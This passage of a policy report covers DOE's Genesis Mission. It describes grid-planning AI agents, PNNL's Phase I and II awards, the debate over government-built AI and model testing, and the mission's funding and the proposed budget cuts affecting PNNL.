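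AI agents that run conventional grid software avoid some of this risk, because the software does the physics calculations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) describes a test of one such agent at Oak Ridge, which used a PNNL manual to set realistic limits for the test grids. Of six levels of task difficulty, the agent solved only the two easiest, and only on grids of 100 and 1,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at these tasks with an OpenAI model, but with a DeepSeek model it failed half of its attempts at the easiest one, after leaving out part of the new load.

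At the third level, the agent had to connect a large new customer and check whether the grid could withstand the loss of any single nearby component. The OpenAI version never simulated any of these failures. Instead, it kept trying to work out what counted as a failure and which components were nearby. Newer language models may do better, but the researchers thought the agent mainly lacked specialized functions and reference material. They attributed its trouble with larger grids to inefficient code, and a later version could handle the easier tasks on a grid with 10,000 buses.

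By September the same agent could find the best settings for a grid with limited transmission, a standard optimization problem, in under 20 rounds of trial and adjustment. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, called its reliability "near-perfect". This is progress on a well-defined task, but the three-hour decisions Elizondo described also involve choosing which tasks to run.

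### The Phase I awards

National laboratories lead 87 of the 278 projects that DOE selected on July 22, 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). PNNL (2026) announced that day that it leads 16 projects and is a partner on 26 others. By comparison, Livermore leads 10, according to DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI focused Genesis Mission* (2026), and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) lists seven for that laboratory. By November, PNNL's list of partner projects had grown to 29.

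PNNL's 16 projects cover a wide range of subjects.

| Field | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, electronics and computing | 4 | Quantum amplifiers, a neutrino experiment, protein-based microelectronics, moving workflows between computers |
| Nuclear fuel, reactors and waste | 3 | Uranium recovery, molten salt reactors, tank waste records |
| Weather and water | 3 | Seasonal forecasts, turbulence in clouds, water supply |
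| Energy equipment and biomass | 3 | Fuel cells, turbines and flow batteries, algae |
| Underground energy | 2 | Geothermal reservoirs, fractures in oil and gas reservoirs |
| Power grid | 1 | Very fast electrical disturbances |

WasteCHAT is PNNL's project on the tank waste at Hanford, where the lab originated. The Hanford cleanup relies on decades of records and on experts whose knowledge DOE could lose when they leave. PNNL will convert an inventory of the tank waste, the inventory's supporting records, and a set of safety analyses into searchable text. Experts will check the labels for details such as the tank and each sample's history. When someone asks a question, WasteCHAT will retrieve relevant passages and a language model will write an answer that cites them. PNNL expects questions spanning decades of chemistry and operations to take minutes to answer instead of days. Engineers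 can use the citations to check an answer, but the citations won't show whether the search missed a relevant record.

The molten salt reactor project aims to make unreliable sensors usable. Operators of these reactors need to know if impurities or corrosion products build up in the hot liquid salt. Electrical probes can measure the salt's chemistry inside the reactor, but each reading is relative to a reference electrode, and the reference electrodes now used in molten salt drift, which makes the readings less accurate over time. Signals from different substances also overlap. PNNL will compare several probes so that AI can learn the drift and subtract it. The AI will then separate the overlapping signals, estimate the salt's condition with a margin of uncertainty and flag unusual readings. The readings could feed a digital twin of the reactor and, eventually, automated control.

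SwiftFlow-EMT, the grid project in the table, will speed up simulations of disturbances too brief for ordinary grid models to capture. Utilities increasingly need these simulations before they connect data centers, solar farms or batteries. A small foundation model will quickly screen many scenarios and select those that need a full physics simulation. This is more cautious than replacing the simulator with AI, but a dangerous scenario that the model wrongly rates as safe might never be fully simulated.

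Several of the awards run for nine months, so results are unlikely before spring 2027. Some teams have set measurable targets. The algae team aims to cut the error in seven-day growth forecasts by at least 30 percent compared with an existing model. It will test the forecasts first on past data withheld from training and then in an indoor pond simulator. The geothermal team wants to replace a simulation that takes about 500 node-hours (hours of work by one unit of a supercomputer) with an AI model that takes no more than a second on one graphics processor.

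None of the 16 projects focuses mainly on weapons, nonproliferation or cyberdefense. Security is more prominent in two projects that PNNL joined as a partner. The Colorado School of Mines leads one on recycling nuclear fuel, which will weigh cost and waste against safeguards that track nuclear material. Georgia Tech leads the other, on small reactors, which will test whether an AI system can keep a simulated plant within safe limits during a cyberattack.

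DOE's list of national challenges includes detecting proliferation threats and speeding up work on nuclear deterrence. But the six DOE offices that issued the call for applications deal with science, energy and cleanup, according to a copy in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, and the NNSA was not among them. This probably explains most of the gap. PNNL also lists its "AI4NS" (AI for national security) projects separately, so the Phase I awards understate its security work.

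### The Phase II awards

PNNL is a partner in three of the larger Phase II projects but leads none. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists two of the three, MAESTRO and MOAT-Core, among 12 awards totaling $159 million.

MAESTRO, led by the University of California, Irvine, concerns geothermal wells in deep, hard rock, where engineers have to open fractures for water to flow through. A language model will coordinate specialized agents that predict how the fractures will grow and whether they might set off earthquakes. The team will use data from 20 sites and hopes to shorten development by up to 35 percent. Kevin Rosso, who also leads the Phase I geothermal project, is PNNL's contact.

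MOAT-Core, led by Lawrence Berkeley, will extend Osprey, a system of AI agents that already helps run nearly a dozen particle accelerators. PNNL was not among the laboratories that began the work under ModCon. The project description calls Osprey's early results impressive but gives no figures.

The third, AI4HPC, is an Argonne-led effort to use AI to update DOE's simulation programs, some of which are decades old. They include NWChem, a chemistry program that PNNL developed. AI can already rewrite short stretches of code, but a program can pass its tests and still produce slightly wrong scientific results. The team will therefore run each task with and without its system under the same conditions and compare completion rates, human effort, time, cost and the scientific correctness of the results.

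## The debate over government-built AI and its cost

Since the FASST proposal, people have argued over whether the government should build its own advanced AI and how much other research it should cut to pay for it.

### The case for building it

Stevens argued in 2024 that companies alone would not meet DOE's scientific and national security needs. He added that officials who regulate AI need expertise independent of the industry, and that DOE could supply it as a "trusted neutral party". He thought no other agency was as well placed, because DOE had the most capable scientific computers, the most scientific data and the largest scientific workforce in the free world.

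SIIA (2024), a software industry trade group with nearly 400 members, told DOE that the market had historically underdeveloped foundation models for science. By 2026 this was less clear. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that July that industry had led the way in building AI models for science. Startups had also raised significant capital for autonomous laboratories, a field that the national laboratories pioneered.

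IFP still thought many of the Genesis Mission's challenges would need purpose-built models. It advised DOE to concentrate on basic science, classified research and problems of national coordination such as the power grid. The weaknesses of existing grid models and agents also suggest a need for purpose-built models. Stevens's claim is now a better argument for DOE building specialized models and tools than for a government rival to the companies' general-purpose models.

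His point about regulators has held up better, since officials have more to evaluate as company models grow stronger. But an expert can test a company's model without having trained an equally powerful one. DOE also looks less neutral than it did in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA have signed memorandums of understanding with the department, and its laboratories belong to the taskforce that helps test such companies' models.

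DOE's computers are no longer hard to match, though its data and instruments still are. IFP put industry's investment in new data centers at more than $100 billion, while DOE's Office of Science has a total budget of about $8 billion a year. DOE has also lost staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* reports that the 2025 losses were especially heavy among people with the skills to make and manage awards, and that many energy innovation programs came to a halt that year.

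Darío Gil made a more urgent argument to a House committee in December 2025. He said AI was speeding up some work by 100 to 10,000 times, Zhang reported. An adversary that adopted it faster than the United States, he said, would be "1,000x better" rather than 10 percent better. By April 2026 he was naming China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Genesis Mission* gives his argument some support. It describes China as matching and in some areas outpacing the United States in scientific publications, research facilities and AI-enabled discovery.

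Gil's speedup figures probably describe single steps of a project, like the figure for PNNL's automated microscope, so whole projects would speed up far less. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production, not to the winner of a sprint to one breakthrough. If Ding is right, the mission's plan to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI may matter more than any model it builds. Competition with China is a reason to have good AI for science, whether or not the government builds it.

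### Openness and testing

When DOE asked for comments on FASST in the fall of 2024, one question was whether it should release its scientific models openly. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) proposed that DOE use test results to decide which parts of a model to release and how strictly to check users' identities. DOE might then publish a model that forecasts electricity demand but give only vetted researchers access to one that designs proteins.

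The center wanted the tests to cover both misuse and technical failures that involve no malicious actor. It suggested that DOE design the tests with the AI Safety Institute and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

SIIA was more concerned about leaks of sensitive training data, which attackers can sometimes reconstruct by probing a finished model. It recommended technologies that protect data while software is using it, so that laboratories could train a model on restricted records without copying them all to one place. These measures would protect the data's owners, but they would not prevent someone from using a model to help make a weapon. SIIA took no position on which models DOE should release or how to test them for dangerous abilities.

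The question became more pressing in August 2026, when DOE launched its initiative on open-weight models. IFP gave a good argument for such models when it listed openness among the few things that would make a new DOE model worth building when companies already have their own. But DOE cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it, so testing has to come before release.

Technical failure is the larger worry with agents that run facilities. According to IFP's summary, one Genesis Mission challenge would create an AI "facility operating system" to plan, schedule and steer experiments at nuclear research facilities in real time. Another would use AI to automate safety analyses and work planning at high-hazard nuclear sites, aiming to halve the time staff spend on planning and documents. Because that target rewards speed, a safety analysis that missed a hazard would still count as a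 success if it saved time.

So far, DOE checks such agents internally, including through the PNNL-led group in ModCon. It does not appear to have named an outside body that must approve an agent before it takes over a facility. The Commerce Department's evaluators look for dangerous capabilities in companies' models, which differs from checking whether an agent can safely run a particular reactor or microscope.

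BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* criticized the executive order that launched the program for lacking public protocols on data access, supplier vetting, intellectual property and when to classify a model derived from government data.

### What companies give and get

Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens and other help to the mission, according to Wilkinson. Many work with DOE through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to about 70 by November. Members contribute computing power, expertise or other support in exchange for access to DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure.

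The $2.5 billion in donated tokens is more than five times what a Senate draft would allow for the mission in fiscal 2027, but DOE can't use tokens to pay a chemist or clean a dataset. Their dollar value also depends on the price the seller sets. If laboratories design their work around donated models and free access ends, DOE may have to pay for the models or redo the work.

SIIA, whose members stood to gain, argued in 2024 that DOE could not reach FASST's planned scale without commercial computing. It advised using several cloud providers and common standards so that no single company could lock the department in. The platform's Model Access Gateway takes a similar approach. IFP considered partnerships worthwhile if federally funded scientists could use private resources and learn from industry experts. It warned against simply handing companies money, data or scientific expertise. At the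 December 2025 hearing, House Democrats had raised related concerns about data privacy and the range of companies involved, MeriTalk reported.

The government keeps control of its instruments, supercomputers, scientific records and the specialized models its laboratories train. It can also keep copies of open-weight models. It doesn't control how companies train their proprietary models, what they charge or when they withdraw a version. Software that shows each partner only part of a dataset could strengthen DOE's position. IFP recommended such software so that companies and laboratories could work together without exposing sensitive intellectual property.

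### Too many goals

The executive order compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. IFP responded that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission had 26 challenges. It urged DOE to choose a handful of them and set a numerical target for each, such as how far electricity prices or the cost of nuclear cleanup should fall. It also wanted DOE to decide whether the challenges or the shared platform came first, because a system built for nuclear cleanup may not suit scientists in general. DOE's call for applications listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

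Some challenges do have numerical targets. For the grid, DOE wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster and at least a 10 percent improvement in cost and reliability. IFP acknowledged that DOE might avoid choosing among challenges because a shorter list would favor some laboratories over others, and members of Congress might oppose a program that did nothing for their states. DOE has since expanded the list to 33 challenges as more agencies joined.

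Funding many projects can make sense at an early stage. DOE received more than 5,000 proposals, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, and chose 278 for Phase I. Many small trials are a cheap way to find out where AI helps, provided DOE knows what would count as failure and ends the trials that fail.

The mission's overall aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade is less clear. It implies growth of about 7.2 percent a year, since 1.072^10 ≈ 2. But productivity is a ratio:

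productivity = research output ÷ research input.

Measured productivity can rise because scientists produce more or because the government spends less. If output stayed the same while spending fell by 20 percent, productivity would rise by 25 percent. DOE would therefore have to publish a measure of output, such as the number of validated materials or working reactor designs, for anyone to judge the result.

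Gil has not settled on one measure. In June 2026 he emphasized creating frontier models for science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. Such models, like most of the measures he offered in December 2025, are tools for research rather than results of it. PNNL's target for analyzing uranium alloy samples is more modest but easy to check.

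### Where the money came from

The executive order included no funding. DOE has paid for the mission with new and existing money and has asked Congress for more.

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget law passed before the mission began | $150 million for DOE and $115 million for the NNSA |
| December 2025 | First awards, including ModCon and the American Science Cloud | More than $320 million |
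| March 2026 | Call for Phase I and Phase II projects | $293 million |
| April 2026 | Request for an Office of AI and Quantum in fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion |
| November 2026 | Senate draft for Genesis work in fiscal 2027 | Up to about $468 million |

These amounts overlap, so adding up the column would count some money twice. The $150 million was mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported DOE's statement that money for the December awards came from the July law and other DOE appropriations. Zhang noted that some of those awards came from competitions DOE had opened in 2024, before the mission existed.

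The December and March rounds totaled about $613 million. Even if DOE had spent all $265 million from the July law on them, it would have needed roughly $348 million from other sources. According to IFP, most of the funding came from DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work the Office of Science was already supporting, or from money that laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves.

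Other agencies have since joined, and about 15 have committed more than $5 billion in total. But on the day of the $5 billion announcement, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

### Whether other research is paying

Scientists' worries predate most of the awards. In November 2025, DOE created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. Adrian Cho of *Science* reported fears that the Office of Science, which funds most of DOE's basic research, would shrink as a result. One former senior manager there doubted that much would change in practice, but thought the office really was being marginalized.

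In April 2026 the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, to $7.14 billion. An analysis published by the Association of American Universities found that major research programs would lose $890 million, or 34 percent. In *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, Zhang (2026) reported a proposed 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research.

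DOE planned to pay for the $1.2 billion AI and quantum office with money that Congress had appropriated for hydrogen hubs, not with savings from the $1.1 billion cut. The office would have supported three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, as well as quantum computing.

Still, the proposed cuts could hurt the mission. One of its challenges is to train AI on atmospheric observations to predict clouds and water supply. The same budget request would close DOE's Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility and end most of its management of Earth and environmental data. PNNL leads three Phase I projects on weather and water, and such work depends on good observations.

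Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, made a broader version of this objection. He welcomed the $293 million but contrasted it with a proposed 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, according to Liu. That cut, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, would be about 16 times the DOE funding round. The foundation has funded research behind AI for decades, and Ramzanali argued that future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

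A more specific charge is that DOE has already moved money out of ordinary grants. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* describes an 18 percent cut to nuclear physics grants in fiscal 2026 and the redirection of another 10 percent to Genesis work. It concludes that one in three researchers whose grants expire that year would not be renewed. Granted AI is a software vendor in the grants business, so its figures need support from DOE's own accounts. Applied one after the other, the two reductions leave 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.74 of the original sum, a loss of about a quarter, so the one-in-three figure must also depend on how many grants were due for renewal.

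In an interview that November, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The disagreement may partly be about what counts as diversion. DOE could be relabeling existing AI projects as Genesis work, which takes no money from their scientists, or ending grants in fields such as nuclear physics to fund AI projects. IFP's account of the funding is compatible with both. Comparing each program's grants before and after the mission began would help settle the matter.

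### Fiscal 2027

Congress has supported the mission but has not accepted the administration's budget. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, which is $125 million more than in 2026 by the committee's count. It would also increase support for AI, including the Genesis Mission. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026).

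Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for the AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson. The Senate draft released in November would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. A stopgap law keeps DOE and its laboratories at fiscal 2026 funding levels until midnight on December 11, 2026.

"We are limited by funding," Gil said that month. He also wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission, which it never did for FASST, so that the mission can outlast the administration.

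### Effects on PNNL

PNNL began losing jobs before the Genesis Mission started. In August 2025, the laboratory planned to eliminate 130 positions, 40 of them vacant, because it was uncertain about the next year's budget, according to *DOE lab to slash 130 jobs as Trump budget cuts loom* (Marshall, 2025). The administration had asked Congress to cut PNNL's budget by more than 30 percent, but Congress had not yet decided. A month later, leaders of the laboratory's National Security Directorate asked staff who worked on radiation and nuclear projects to volunteer for layoffs, according to *PNNL seeking more volunteers for layoffs* (Beaver, 2025). The laboratory eliminated an estimated 400 jobs that year.

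For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $619 million for PNNL, $157 million or 20 percent less than its current DOE funding. Beaver (2026), in *PNNL faces deeper workforce cuts under proposed federal budget*, gave the main changes:

| Source of PNNL's funding | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Renewable energy, fuels and related research | Down more than $94 million (81%) |
| Office of Science | Down nearly $88 million (39%) |
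| Office of Electricity | Down nearly $5 million (9%) |
| Cybersecurity and energy security | Down more than $4 million (27%) |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | Up $43.5 million (22%) |

PNNL's Office of Science funding would fall three times as steeply as the office's overall budget, largely because the laboratory does so much biological and environmental research. The increase for nonproliferation fits the mission's security goals, but the cuts to cybersecurity and grid research do not.

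Genesis grants would replace only a small part of the proposed cut. Phase I awards range from $500,000 to $750,000. If PNNL received the maximum for all 42 awards announced in July 2026 that involve it, and shared none of the money with partners, it would get a one-time total of $31.5 million, about a fifth of the proposed cut. PNNL also receives money through ModCon, the American Science Cloud and its Phase II projects, but its total from the mission is not public.

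Friends of PNNL, a local group that lobbies for the laboratory, estimated that the request could eliminate 1,000 or more jobs, about one in six of the 6,043 staff that PNNL listed in early 2026. Losses on that scale look unlikely if the final budget resembles the House bill, which would raise the Office of Science's funding. But scientists could leave before the vote. Doug Ray, a former PNNL executive and member of the group, told Beaver he was sure that the best people were already looking for work elsewhere.
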